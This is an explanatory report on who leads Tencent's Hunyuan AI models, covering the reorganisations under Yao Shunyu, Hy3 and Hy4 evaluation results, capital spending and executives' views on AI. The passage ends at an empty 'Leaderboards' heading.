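# Who leads Tencent's Hunyuan AI models, and what they think about AI

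## Tencent, Hunyuan and the people who led it before Yao Shunyu

Tencent is a Chinese internet company based in Shenzhen. Pony Ma and four partners founded it in 1998, and its shares have traded in Hong Kong since 2004. Its best-known product is the messaging app WeChat, called Weixin in mainland China. The company also publishes video games, sells advertising and runs a cloud-computing business. More than a billion people use its communication and social services, according to Tencent's *About Us* page.

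Hunyuan (混元, now also "Hy") is the family of AI models that Tencent builds for these products and sells to other companies. It includes language models and models that generate images, video and three-dimensional objects. The team that builds them has the same name. When Hunyuan launched publicly in September 2023, Tencent said it had connected 50 of its own products to the model. Tencent Meeting used it to write minutes, Tencent Docs to draft text, and the advertising business to produce copy. By January 2026, Tencent Cloud reported over 900 internal "business scenarios", a looser unit, since one product can contain many scenarios. Hunyuan models also run in Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot app.

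### The terms

Cao (2023), in *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises*, defines a foundation model as a deep-learning algorithm that learns from vast amounts of raw internet data and that developers can adapt to many applications. The model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

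Parameter counts for recent Hunyuan language models are hard to compare unless they specify total or active parameters. These models use a design called mixture of experts, in which the network contains many smaller sub-networks, the "experts", and a selection mechanism switches on only a few of them for each token. Total parameters are the size of the whole network, and active parameters are the part used for a given token. Hunyuan 2.0 has 406 billion total and 32 billion active parameters, so it uses about a thirteenth of the network at a time. Hy3 preview, which Caixin's *Tencent Unveils First Major AI Model Update Under New Leadership* (2026) covered in April, has 295 billion total and 21 billion active. The total mostly determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count mostly determines how much computation each token requires.

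A company releases a model with open weights when it publishes the trained parameters, so that others can download, run and modify the model on their own machines. Post-training follows the first large training run and shapes how the model follows instructions, reasons and refuses requests. In July 2025, Tencent released its small open-weight models in pairs, with the model from the large run labelled "Pretrain" and the same model after post-training labelled "Instruct" (Tencent, 2025). Yicai's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*, from November 2026, reports that the Hunyuan team named post-training as the area where its newest model, Hy4, especially needs to improve.

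### Who decides, who builds and who sells

Pony Ma (Ma Huateng) is Tencent's chairman and chief executive. He is responsible for strategy and overall direction, according to the company's official profile, *MA Huateng (Pony Ma)*. Martin Lau (Lau Chi Ping) joined from Goldman Sachs in 2005, has been president since 2006 and manages day-to-day operations, according to Tencent's *LAU Chi Ping (Martin Lau)*. Below them are six business groups, two of which matter for Hunyuan.

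The Technology Engineering Group (TEG) supplies the rest of Tencent with data centres, networks and shared technical platforms. Lu Shan has led it since May 2012, according to Tencent's *LU Shan*. The Hunyuan research departments belong to TEG, so Lu is the senior executive responsible for building the models. The Cloud and Smart Industries Group (CSIG), led by chief executive Dowson Tong (Tong Taosang, or Tang Daosheng in mainland spelling), sells cloud services and AI to businesses. Its customers pay to use Hunyuan but have no say in how TEG trains it.

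That division of labour has become less clear. Since 2025 Tong, who heads the business-facing group, has also run Tencent's main consumer chatbot, Yuanbao, along with the QQ Browser, the Sogou keyboard, the ima app and Tencent Docs, according to Tencent's *TONG Taosang (Dowson Tong)*. He also jointly oversees the company's Technology Committee, which TEG leads. According to Shenzhen Daily's *Tencent restructures AI unit* (2025), the strategy for Tong's apps is to use Tencent's own models together with advanced open-source ones, so Lu's engineers have to compete for a place in their own company's products.

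### Tencent AI Lab, 2016 to 2025

Tencent publishes the four executives' posts, so they are easy to establish. The evidence about the scientists below them varies in strength. A company announcement establishes who received a title and when, but seldom why, and companies announce arrivals more readily than departures. An internal notice seen by reporters is nearly as reliable on whether a reorganisation happened, since staff have to act on it, but the public gets only what the reporter passes on. Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026), which reported the lab's end in March 2026, relies on such a notice. Reports from unnamed people deserve the least weight. Such people are often right about a departure but wrong, or guessing, about the reasons and what comes next.

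Tencent founded AI Lab in April 2016 and placed it in TEG. In early 2017 it hired Zhang Tong as executive director. (Zhang is his family name; Dowson Tong's is Tong.) He had run the big-data laboratory of the search company Baidu and had worked at IBM and Yahoo. According to the South China Morning Post's *Tencent names Zhang Tong head of its artificial intelligence lab*, which drew on a Tencent statement, he had 50 scientists for research and more than 200 engineers to apply the results to games, social media and other products. Synced's *Tencent AI Lab Director Leaves* (2019) dates his appointment to 23 February 2017, while Gao's *Tencent sets up AI research lab in Seattle* (2017) gives 23 March. He probably started in February and Tencent announced it a month later.

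On 2 May 2017 Tencent named Yu Dong, a speech-recognition specialist from Microsoft, as a deputy director of the lab who would run its new Seattle branch. Tencent (2017) gave the lab's two aims as fundamental research and technical support for the company's businesses, and said more than a hundred products already used the lab's technology. Executives also described the lab as free of performance targets, according to Shen (2019), though it was still expected to provide other divisions with working technology.

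The company also had other AI laboratories. Shen lists a separate WeChat AI team inside the WeChat group, and Youtu Lab, a computer-vision laboratory under Jia Jiaya in what was then the Social Networking Group. No one below the top of the company oversaw all of them.

Zhang Tong stayed less than two years. Synced, citing several sources, dated his departure to 31 December 2018. A Tencent spokesperson confirmed to Shen that he was going back to academia but did not name the university or a successor. Li (2019) reported in *Former Tencent AI Chief to Head New Sinovation-Backed Hong Kong Lab* that by March 2019 he was on the faculty of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and about to head a new laboratory there with the investment firm Sinovation Ventures.

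Tencent had meanwhile created a robotics laboratory, Robotics X. Zhao's *Tencent Establishes Robotics X Lab, Mapping out Plan for Tencent AI Lab* covered its announcement by a vice president, Yao Xing, along with a press report that Zhang Zhengyou, a researcher with twenty years at Microsoft, would probably join it. Zhang did join, and he went on to lead AI Lab too, though it is unclear exactly when he took over. Tencent Tech's *Tencent’s First T17 Scientist* describes him as the leader of both laboratories and reports his promotion to the 17th grade of the company's research ladder, which no one had reached before.

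Yu Dong stayed at Tencent for about seven years after Zhang Tong left and worked on Hunyuan itself, on text and on multimodal generation (multimodal models handle images, sound or video as well as text). The evidence that he left in late 2025 is weak. Pandaily's *Tencent AI Lab Deputy Director Yu Dong Reportedly Departs* (2025) relayed another outlet's report, which relied on unnamed sources, and Tencent had not responded.

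### Jiang Jie and the launch of September 2023

Hunyuan's commercial roots lie in advertising at least as much as in basic research, so it did not grow only out of AI Lab. *分钟级大模型应用搭建 加速企业智能化创新*, a slide deck by Wang, a regional director at Tencent Cloud, starts the family's history with large models for recommending advertisements, built between 2020 and 2022. A Hunyuan language model with a trillion parameters followed in 2021–2022, and in May 2023 Tencent's advertising, meeting and document products began to use Hunyuan. The name is therefore older than the product that Tencent launched in 2023.

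Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice president and technical executive, presented that product. His rise is harder to document than Zhang Tong's hiring. Tencent's launch announcement gives him no title beyond vice president and summarizes his speech as a history of the company's engineering, from model algorithms to machine-learning frameworks to AI infrastructure. In March 2026, Caixin reported on a notice that removed Jiang from oversight of AI Lab. Together, the two sources indicate that he was the senior technical figure for both Hunyuan and the older lab during this period, presumably under Lu Shan, whose group housed the lab. Neither source gives the date he took charge of Hunyuan or the lab.

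Tencent launched Hunyuan on 7 September 2023 at its Global Digital Ecosystem Summit in Shenzhen, some months after Baidu and Alibaba had released their own models. Tencent said the model had more than 100 billion parameters and was trained on more than two trillion tokens. The Reuters report *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use* compared the parameter count with the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020 and the 70 billion of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Outsiders had no weights to inspect to check Tencent's figures. Wang's timeline lists the release of an open-weight Hunyuan language model, Hunyuan-Large, in November 2024.

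Tong presented Hunyuan as a product, describing its command of Chinese, its writing and its logical reasoning. He told customers they could use it through an API (an interface by which one company's software calls another's) or build their own industry models on it. Jiang spoke about the technology and the field. He said that China had more than 130 large language models by July and that "a war of a hundred models has begun", and he reported how many Tencent businesses already used Hunyuan. Accounts disagree on which man gave the model's size. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hunyuan large language model* (2023) and Jiemian's *Tencent debuts large language model Hunyuan* credit Tong, whereas Cao credits Jiang, and Tencent's announcement puts the numbers in its passage on Jiang's speech. Both men may well have cited them.

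Tencent did not say why the head of its cloud division, CSIG, presented a model that another division had built, but probably the main reason is that the release was for CSIG's customers. In September 2023 the public could not yet use a Hunyuan chatbot, and Cao reported that its debut remained on hold. Companies in China could get access to the model through Tencent Cloud, for testing and for building applications. Tencent Cloud had also opened a "model as a service" business that June, with more than 50 ready-made solutions for 20 industries, and Hunyuan gave it a general model of Tencent's own to sell alongside them.

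Tong again presented Hunyuan's new models at a Tencent summit in May 2025, long after Yuanbao had opened to the public. KrASIA's *Tencent doubles down on agentic AI with latest Hunyuan updates* reports that he placed Hunyuan's Turbo S model among the world's top eight on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. Someone who saw only these presentations would have taken him for the head of Hunyuan.

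### Two departments, April 2025

On 29 April 2025, Tencent announced that it had set up two new departments for its models, one for large language models and one for multimodal models, according to Caixin's *Tencent Restructures AI Unit* (2025). Shenzhen Daily adds two supporting units. The Data Platform Department was to manage the data for large models from end to end, and the Machine Learning Platform Department was to build a single platform for training and running the models. On paper, Hunyuan had separate teams for text and for images and video, with shared data and computing infrastructure.

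Shenzhen Daily names no head for either department. On the multimodal side, the best-documented early figure is Hu Han, who came from Microsoft Research Asia in early 2025 and led the work on vision foundation models. Cheng, in *Tencent’s Hunyuan may shift toward world models after leadership change*, calls him both the "multimodal chief" and the head of multimodal understanding. The second title is narrower, since understanding images is separate from generating them. Bo Liefeng later headed the department, but he cannot have been its first head, because Wu and Li (2026) report in *Tencent Is Reshaping Hunyuan’s Multimodal AI Team, Source Says* that he joined the Hunyuan team only in July 2025.

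Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, is the first person clearly identified as leading Tencent's language-model work. Tencent appointed him chief AI scientist and head of the language-model department on 17 December 2025. Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) calls that department newly established, although Tencent had announced one under the same name eight months earlier. Either Tencent rebuilt the department for Yao or the description is imprecise, and it is unclear who ran it during those eight months. In July 2026, Tencent reunited its language and multimodal teams under Yao, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds Multimodal, LLM Teams Into New AI Unit* (2026).

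## The appointment of Yao Shunyu and the reorganisation that followed

Yao Shunyu became known for his research on agents, programs in which a language model uses tools such as a search engine or a code editor to carry out a task over many steps. He comes from Hefei in eastern China and studied at Tsinghua University in the "Yao Class", a selective computer-science programme that the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao founded. In 2019 he began a doctorate at Princeton. He had worked on computer vision but switched to language because he thought it had more potential, according to 零态LT's *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* (2026). Caixin adds that he chose to study OpenAI's GPT-2 when Google's BERT was the dominant language model.

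Yao's best-known method, ReAct (2022), combines reasoning and acting, which language models had mostly done separately. A ReAct agent writes down what it needs to find out, takes an action such as a web search, reads the result and reasons again before the next action. With Tree of Thoughts (2023), a model drafts several lines of reasoning, judges which look promising and goes back when one fails. Yao also worked on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. A fix counts only if the software then passes its own tests. He joined OpenAI in June 2024 and contributed to Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports.

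Another AI researcher is also called Yao Shunyu in Latin letters. He writes the last character differently (姚顺宇, where Tencent's Yao is 姚顺雨), trained as a physicist, and worked at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind in 2025. Tencent's Yao did research at Google during his doctorate, so a mention of Google does not distinguish the two. Tencent also uses the English name Vinces Yao for its chief scientist.

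### The hiring

Bloomberg News reported in September 2025 that Tencent had hired Yao, on a package that its sources put at up to 100 million yuan, according to The Daily Star's *Tencent hires top OpenAI researcher* (2025). GMT8 Press' *Tencent denies rumors* (2025) covered the denial in Tencent's internal newsletter and described the rumour as a 100-million salary to join the company. That denial could concern the pay, the hiring or both, but since Yao did go to Tencent, it is most plausible as a denial of the pay.

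Accounts also disagree on when he started. The technology site 智东西 reports in *姚顺雨，完成腾讯混元组织大一统* (2026) that he joined quietly in September 2025. 零态LT dates his formal entry to December, after Tencent's recruiters had noticed him at an academic conference in 2024 and kept in touch for more than a year. Sinica Podcast's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026) also gives December. Most likely, he started in September without a public post, which fits Bloomberg's report, and December is when Tencent announced his titles.

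In a public conversation in June 2026, Yao said his most important reason for joining Tencent was its culture, according to the transcript in 超角度's *姚顺雨汤道生对话实录* (2026). He said Tencent's top executives had been frank with him about what the company did badly.

### The announcement of 17 December 2025

Tencent announced Yao's appointment together with a reorganisation of its model research. He became chief AI scientist in the CEO/President's Office, where he reports to Tencent's president, Martin Lau. He also became head of the language-model department and of a new AI Infra Department. In those two posts he reports to Lu Shan, the head of TEG, where the engineers remained.

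李 (2025), in *架构重组、引入OpenAI顶尖人才 腾讯的AI战略要变了?*, sets out what the three new departments do:

- The AI Infra Department builds the systems for training a model across many machines and for running it efficiently afterwards.
- The AI Data Department builds the training data and the tests that measure the models.
- The Data Computing Platform Department connects Tencent's big-data systems with its machine-learning platform.

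The language-model department is not among them, so Yao probably took over the one that Tencent had set up in April 2025.

Z Finance's *中国AI最有权力的数据掌舵人* (2026), a survey of the people who run data at Chinese AI companies, names the heads of the other two departments. Liu Yuhong headed AI Data and Chen Peng the Data Computing Platform, and both reported to Jiang Jie, who had presented Hunyuan in 2023. Wang Di became deputy general manager of AI Infra under Yao. So in December 2025 Yao controlled the language models and the systems that trained them, while Jiang's side of the organisation still controlled the training data and the evaluations.

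Liu had been at Tencent since 2005 and had built its real-time data systems. Z Finance also describes him as a former head of the Hunyuan large model who led the training of a trillion-parameter version and the early development of Yuanbao. That makes him the most likely person to have run the language models before Yao, though Z Finance does not give dates for the role.

### The changes of 2026

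Yu Dong of Tencent's old AI Lab reportedly left in late 2025, but his departure remains unconfirmed. In March 2026 Tencent dissolved the lab, folded it into the Hunyuan team and removed Jiang Jie from its oversight, according to the internal notice that Caixin reported.

In May a rumour spread that Yao himself was leaving. DoNews' *姚顺雨要离职？腾讯：纯属子虚乌有* (2026) reports that Tencent called it pure invention. On 21 November he was still answering questions on Reddit with the rest of the Hunyuan team.

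Tencent confirmed in July that it had hired a second researcher from OpenAI, Tian Yonglong, who had worked with Yao there. 郑 (2026) reported on 8 July, in *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯*, that Tian had joined the language-model department, although his field is computer vision and he was to work on models that take in images as well as text. So Yao's department was already recruiting for work that overlapped with the multimodal department's. Wu and Li report that Zhong Zhao, who led work on the algorithms for generating images and video from text, left Tencent around the same time.

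Two weeks later Tencent announced that it was merging the two departments into a Foundation Model Department under Yao. *腾讯再调内部AI架构* (黄, 2026) dates the announcement to 23 July, while Wu and Li give 24 July, when much of the coverage appeared. Tencent said it wanted to make research more efficient, improve coordination and see how far a single model for all media could go. The merger put Yao in charge of text, images, video, speech and 3D.

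The August changes are less certain. Wu and Li, citing one source close to Tencent, reported that the role of Bo Liefeng, the former head of the multimodal department, would probably change, and that Tian might become the real head of multimodal work. The same source said that a senior researcher from Kling AI, Kuaishou's video-generation business, had returned to Tencent but joined its games business, not Hunyuan. 字母AI's *姚顺雨重整腾讯多模态路线* (2026) cited press reports that Lin Xudong, who had led multimodal understanding at Elon Musk's xAI, had joined Hunyuan to lead its algorithms for multimodal generation.

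The source was right about Tian. On 9 September the news site The Paper reported in *腾讯混元团队更迭* (2026) that he had moved into the CEO/President's Office as head of Hunyuan's multimodal work and reported directly to Yao. TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026) also describes the appointment as reported, not announced. Neither article mentions a new post for Bo.

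According to Z Finance, Yao took over the AI Data Department from Liu Yuhong on 28 September and reports to Lu Shan in that post too. If this is correct, Yao now controls the models, the training systems, the data and the tests, and Jiang Jie has lost another of the units that reported to him in December 2025. Of those units, only the Data Computing Platform Department is still known to report to Jiang. Z Finance cites no notice for the change and warns that some of the posts in its overview may be wrong or out of date.

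On 8 October provincial television showed Yao sitting next to Pony Ma when officials visited Tencent's headquarters. 零态LT emphasises the seating because a long-serving executive would normally sit there. The seating is a sign of favour, but the reporting lines are much better evidence of what Yao controls.

| Post or unit, December 2026 | Who | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Overall strategy | Pony Ma | Company profile |
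| Daily operations | Martin Lau | Company profile |
| TEG | Lu Shan | Company profile |
| Chief AI scientist | Yao Shunyu | Announced, December 2025 |
| AI Infra Department | Yao Shunyu | Announced, December 2025 |
| Foundation Model Department | Yao Shunyu | Announced, July 2026 |
| AI Data Department | Yao Shunyu | Reported, September 2026 |
| Multimodal models | Tian Yonglong, under Yao | Reported, September 2026 |
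| Multimodal generation algorithms | Lin Xudong | Reported, August 2026 |
| Data Computing Platform Department | Chen Peng, under Jiang Jie | Reported for December 2025, no later information |
| CSIG and the Yuanbao app | Dowson Tong | Company profile |

### How the work changed

Yao said in the June conversation that the team rebuilt much of its infrastructure for the third generation of Hunyuan and greatly changed its data and evaluations, according to 量子位's *姚顺雨现身！公开回应腾讯AI落后了吗？* (2026). Z Finance specifies that the rebuilding covered the first large training run and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards successful attempts.

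Tencent had previously trained on a lot of data that was not good enough, 郑 reports. Before Hy3 came out, Yao cut much of the useless data and concentrated on quality, though exactly how much he cut is unclear. Tencent has also spent more on data from outside suppliers, according to Z Finance, and has joined an investment in UniPat AI, a start-up that makes synthetic training data and tests for models. Z Finance thinks Yao took over the data department for the same purpose. With one person in charge, the team can find a weakness in the model, buy or generate data to correct it, and retrain without negotiating between departments.

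He also tied the models more closely to Tencent's products. The Hunyuan team sent its strongest post-training staff to work on Yuanbao first, because Yao considered the app's daily users as important to the model as to the product. Tencent said it later gathered feedback from more than 50 products between the preview of Hy3 and its full release (quoted in Willison, 2026, *tencent/Hy3*). For Hy4, the team built training data around the work of Tencent's software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts.

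Tencent now regularly releases a preview before the full version of a model. It released Hy3 preview in late April and Hy3 in early July, then Hy4 preview on 28 August and Hy4 on 4 November, so each preview was in use for about ten weeks before the full version. On the model's information page, *Hy4 Preview*, Tencent explains that it would "rather ship early and hear what breaks".

Hy3 is a clearer test of this method than Hy4, because its preview and full version are the same size and the main change between them was more post-training on better data. 郑 reports that in Tencent's evaluation on real usage logs, the full version made half as many common-sense errors as the preview, and its hallucination rate fell by more than half. Hy4 also improved on its preview. Tencent reported that its hallucination rate fell from 12.95% to 7.2%, and errors from unsupported assumptions fell from 23.1%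 to 5.6%. But Tencent had also enlarged Hy4's first training run, so user feedback can't be credited with all of that improvement.

In August Tencent warned that Hy4 preview spent too long reasoning about complex tasks. Users made the same complaint about Hy4 in November, and the team called overthinking the hardest behaviour to fix in post-training, Yicai reports.

### How good the models are

Tencent had 163 of its own experts rate the output of Hy4 preview and other models on 203 engineering tasks without knowing which model had produced each output. Hy4 preview scored 2.99 on average against 2.92 for GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. It won 46.8% of the comparisons, tied 12.8% and lost 40.4%. Against Kimi K3, from another Chinese company, Moonshot, it averaged 2.99 to 2.94, winning 51.2% of the comparisons, tying 7.9% and losing 40.9%.

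These leads are small enough that they could be luck. The percentages correspond to 95 wins and 82 losses against GLM 5.3, and 104 wins and 83 losses against Kimi K3. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide more than a third of the time in the first comparison and about one time in seven in the second. The raters also worked for the company whose experts had helped to shape the training data. Blind rating stopped them from favouring a model by name, but Hy4 preview still had the advantage of training on their kind of work. Tencent described the result only as "slightly ahead", and the results suggest that Hy4 preview was about level with two strong open-weight models on the kind of engineering Tencent does.

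The finance test of the full Hy4 was better designed. The Hunyuan team ran it with Tencent's financial-technology business. It was again blind, with 579 tasks and 213 finance professionals as raters, 153 of them from outside institutions. Hy4 averaged 3.04 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 2.97, while Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 both averaged 2.68.

Hy4's lead of 0.36 over Kimi and GLM is much larger than any gap in the engineering test, but its lead of 0.07 over DeepSeek is not. Tencent's announcement gives no win rates or margins of error to judge the smaller lead by. The comparison included no closed models. Tencent had also trained Hy4 on tens of thousands of tasks from real financial work, so the result shows that the specialised training worked but is little evidence of Hy4's general ability.

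Tencent concedes that Hy4 is far behind the best closed models. The gap is widest on the company's own hardest tests, which cover frontier mathematics, long software projects, improving AI models and answering questions about images, according to 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！* (2026). Hy4 also trails OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the published benchmarks, though it beats DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on several of them. Tencent's admission is more informative than either blind test because a company has little reason to invent a weakness at a product launch.

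智东西 also tried Hy4 before its release. It asked for a 3D model of Tencent's penguin mascot, and Hy4 delivered a first version in 17 minutes and improved it over six rounds of corrections. Hy4 kept getting the left eye wrong until it enlarged the reference picture. It could also operate desktop WeChat accurately but slowly.

Usage figures show that people are trying the models. In the week to 6 September, Hy4 preview was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. It processed 14.7 trillion of the service's 115 trillion tokens that week. The Paper reported a 379% rise from the previous week, but the model had been released only three days before that week ended. According to Huang, Hy3's first-week use was more than 68 times that of Hy2, though Hy3 was free on OpenRouter at the time.

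It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to Yao. Tong praised him for simplifying the work and said that Hy3 was much better than earlier models, but Tong sells those models. Tencent's capital expenditure also nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and Hy4 preview has more than twice as many parameters as Hy3.

Tencent made little progress in image and video generation. Wu and Li report that, as of August 2026, its latest image model dated from September 2025 and its latest video model from November 2025. The video model, HunyuanVideo-1.5, cannot produce a clip with matching sound in one step, and it has trouble matching lip movements to speech. Alibaba, ByteDance and Kling AI had all made breakthroughs in video with synchronised sound that year.

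Wu and Li overstate the delay when they write that Tencent had released no new multimodal model since November 2025, because it released Hy World 2.0 in April 2026. That model turns text, images or video into 3D scenes that developers can use in games. 智东西 also reports that the 2025 image model ranked first among Chinese open-source models on LMArena, a public ranking, but that comparison leaves out closed and foreign competitors. Yao took charge of image and video only in July 2026, so most of the delay came before then. Hy4 does not end the delay, because its new visual ability is understanding images, not generating them.

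## What Tencent's leaders have said and promised about AI

### Pony Ma

Pony Ma was calm about AI for years and became openly anxious in 2026. In 2018 he set out four principles: AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. In 2023 he compared AI with electricity and argued against hurrying. 电厂's *三年态度大变，对于AI马化腾不想再等了* (2026) collects his later remarks:

- January 2024, to staff: Tencent had caught up with the leading group, or was "at least not too far behind". He expected no big AI-native app soon and wanted AI to make existing products more efficient.
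- January 2025, to staff: AI would help advertising grow, Tencent would keep building up computing power, and every business group should put large models to use in its products.
- January 2026: Tencent had its own rhythm in AI, and its style was to move steadily.
- May 2026, to shareholders, when asked whether Tencent was behind: a year earlier the company thought it had boarded the boat, then found that the boat leaked. Now it was standing on board but could not yet sit down, and he wanted the boat to go faster.
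- 11 November 2026, to staff on Tencent's 28th anniversary: the wave had already reached them, and even core businesses that looked secure were at risk. Half the staff should defend those businesses while the other half fought new battles.

The remark about a leaking boat probably referred to the Hunyuan models of spring 2025. 零态LT reads it the same way and credits Yao Shunyu with fixing the models.

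定焦One's *腾讯不佛了* (2026) dates the wave remarks to 16 November and adds that management called AI a matter of life and death for the company. The earlier date is more likely, because 电厂 ties the speech to the anniversary event.

Tencent had increased its spending well before Ma's tone changed. According to 动察Beating's *腾讯还有梦想* (2026), its capital expenditure was 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8 billion in the second, more in six months than the 79.2 billion it spent in all of 2025. On the August earnings call, Ma said Tencent was building a "brand-new, AI-enabled" version of itself. The November speech was therefore more an attempt to get staff in the older businesses to follow the strategy Tencent was already paying for than a change of strategy.

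### Martin Lau

Martin Lau has had to defend that spending to investors. The second-quarter figures below come from Tencent's results release and 零态LT, and the third-quarter figures come from 电厂 and *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). A dollar is worth about seven yuan.

| Billion yuan | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | 52.8 | 81.4 |
| Growth from a year earlier | 176% | 527% |
| Capital expenditure actually paid | 59.3 | 65.1 |
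| Free cash flow | −13.8 | −69.1 |
| Free cash flow without prepayments for computing | 37.6 | 16.9 |

Going by the last two rows, Tencent prepaid about 51 billion yuan for computing in the second quarter and 86 billion in the third. The 527% figure overstates the growth. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, said on the November call that adding prepayments to capital expenditure counts some money twice. He preferred the 65.1 billion that Tencent actually paid, which is a little over three times the figure a year earlier.

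The new AI products also lose money. Tencent's adjusted operating profit fell 6% in the third quarter, to 68.1 billion yuan. Without those products, profit would have risen 8%, to 83.3 billion, so they cost the company about 15 billion yuan.

In August, Tencent told worried investors that it could always rent out the computing power. Mitchell said this would bring a "decent return in an immediate timeframe", but that Tencent expected more from building its own models, according to The Next Web's *Tencent’s AI compute bill outgrew its cash flow*. Lau said Tencent could make a profit of more than 30% by reselling capacity it had prepaid for months earlier, 零态LT reports. By November, Tencent was renting out some of its AI chips, which was one reason its cloud revenue grew 35% in the third quarter.

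Lau expects the finances to improve markedly in 2028, according to 第一财经's *腾讯：资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值* (2026). By then Tencent will have built most of the infrastructure and can keep using it to train and run models. He also expects equipment to be much cheaper in 2028, and the efficiency of training and running models to multiply every year.

Those two forecasts are also reasons against buying so much now. If equipment will soon be much cheaper and do more, what Tencent bought in 2026 will quickly lose value, and the option of renting it out will be worth less too. The case for spending early therefore depends on what Tencent would lose by waiting, which is the danger Ma described to staff.

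A new US rule restricts overseas data centres from supplying Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing power. Lau said on 18 November that this hurts every Chinese developer, whether it rents capacity abroad or builds it there, and that Tencent's next model may take longer. He said Chinese chips could fully support running finished models, and he expected all Chinese developers to depend on domestic chips eventually. His admission of a possible delay is credible because it could only disappoint investors. His prediction about domestic chips is weaker evidence because he gave no date by which they would be good enough for training.

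He has also changed his mind about whether Chinese customers will pay for AI. In August 2025 he told analysts that in China "it's actually very hard to use the user-paid model", according to Reuters' *Tencent provides a timely AI reality check* (2025). In November 2026 he argued that AI services avoid the piracy that had held back business software in China, and said that some users of WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, spend up to 40,000 yuan a month on tokens.

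Lau said WorkBuddy's annualised revenue was over $500 million. As 卫夕指北 points out, Tencent extrapolated that figure from seven days around the launch of Hy4 and the end of a free offer. It is also gross revenue, before Tencent pays other companies for some of the models WorkBuddy uses. The sales show that businesses will pay for AI, but the figure is a poor guide to a full year's revenue and does not establish whether WorkBuddy makes a profit.

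Lau said Yuanbao was not as successful as Tencent had expected, and the company has cut its spending on it sharply. He has higher hopes for Xiaowei, a WeChat assistant with 30 million daily users. Tencent wants to open it to all 1.4 billion WeChat users.

### Dowson Tong

Dowson Tong talks about AI mainly as a product that businesses must find worth buying. In his public conversation with Yao on 5 June 2026, which Sinica Podcast published in translation, he warned that companies cannot keep investing in AI if staff do not use the products or the return is too small. He also said customers and colleagues had told him they were anxious about the cost of tokens, because agents use so many.

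Tong explained why AI products are harder to build than earlier software. An ordinary program has a fixed set of functions, and its makers can test each one. Users can ask an AI product for anything, so its makers have to work out in advance what a good answer looks like and how to test for it. Tong also said AI now writes most of the code at Tencent, while engineers spend more time on design and checking.

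Tong used the word "alignment" several times to mean that the product and model teams should agree on what counts as a good answer, and that the model should match the style users want. He said that if the teams disagree, the training becomes muddled and the product behaves unpredictably. AI safety researchers use the word differently, to mean making an AI system's goals match what people intend.

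Asked that day whether Tencent was slow, Tong said a company with so many businesses could hardly lead in all of them, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯AI，终于等来一张新牌* (2026).

Tencent lets its business customers use models other than Hunyuan. WorkBuddy runs on models from many developers, and Lau said it had become the largest customer of almost all of China's open-weight models. So Tencent benefits from other companies' open models as well as its own.

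### Yao Shunyu's essay

Yao has explained his thinking at greater length than the other three. In *The Second Half*, he argues that AI research has reached half-time and that the hard part is now choosing what AI should do. He wrote the essay in 2025, while still at OpenAI, so it was not meant to justify Tencent's strategy.

Yao writes that in the first half, researchers won recognition for new methods. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, has more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation test it used has about 1,300. Methods were harder to invent than tests, and a good method worked on many problems.

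Those methods have now combined into what Yao calls a recipe: train a model on a huge amount of text, use a lot of data and computing power, and let the model reason before it acts. Reinforcement learning had long worked only in narrow settings, and an agent that mastered one game was no better at the next. Researchers concentrated on the learning algorithm, and OpenAI built environments for agents to practise in, but Yao says the missing piece was prior knowledge, which models get from training on text.

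Yao explains the role of reasoning with a puzzle. Suppose one of two boxes contains a million dollars and the other is empty. A random choice is worth $500,000 on average, but if endless empty boxes are added, it is worth nothing. An agent's possible thoughts are like those empty boxes, because there are endlessly many and none changes the outside world, so letting an agent think should make it worse. In practice, thinking helps. Yao suggests this is because the model's training text contained similar thoughts, which prepare it to choose well, but he admits he cannot fully explain it.

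The recipe makes the old kind of research less worthwhile. A new method designed for one task might improve results by 5%, while the next general model improves them by 30% without targeting that task. Harder tests don't help for long, because the recipe soon solves them too.

Yao then turns to what he calls the utility problem. AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and most people on law exams, yet economic output had hardly changed. He thinks the root cause may be that researchers test AI under unrealistic conditions, and he gives two examples:

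- In most tests the model works alone from start to finish. In real work, such as customer service, it has to keep talking to a person.
- Tests treat each task as separate and average the scores. A human engineer gets better at working on a company's code as she gets to know it, and standard tests do not measure that kind of learning.

His solution is to design tests that reflect useful work, apply the recipe, and invent new methods where it fails.

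Yao's diagnosis is the weakest step in the argument. Unrealistic tests could explain why capable models disappoint at work, but so could high costs, frequent errors or the time companies need to reorganise. Yao gives examples but no measurements, and Tong's customers worry about token bills, which suggests that cost is a factor. The advice holds even if the diagnosis is incomplete, because a developer that tests models on realistic work will also notice errors and high costs.

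The essay also explains why Tencent appealed to him. If good problems are scarce, a company with hundreds of products has plenty. In June 2026 he said Tencent's products also give a model context, or knowledge of what a user or business is doing, which he expects to be a lasting advantage. This argument suits his employer, but it follows from what he wrote before he joined.

### Leaderboards

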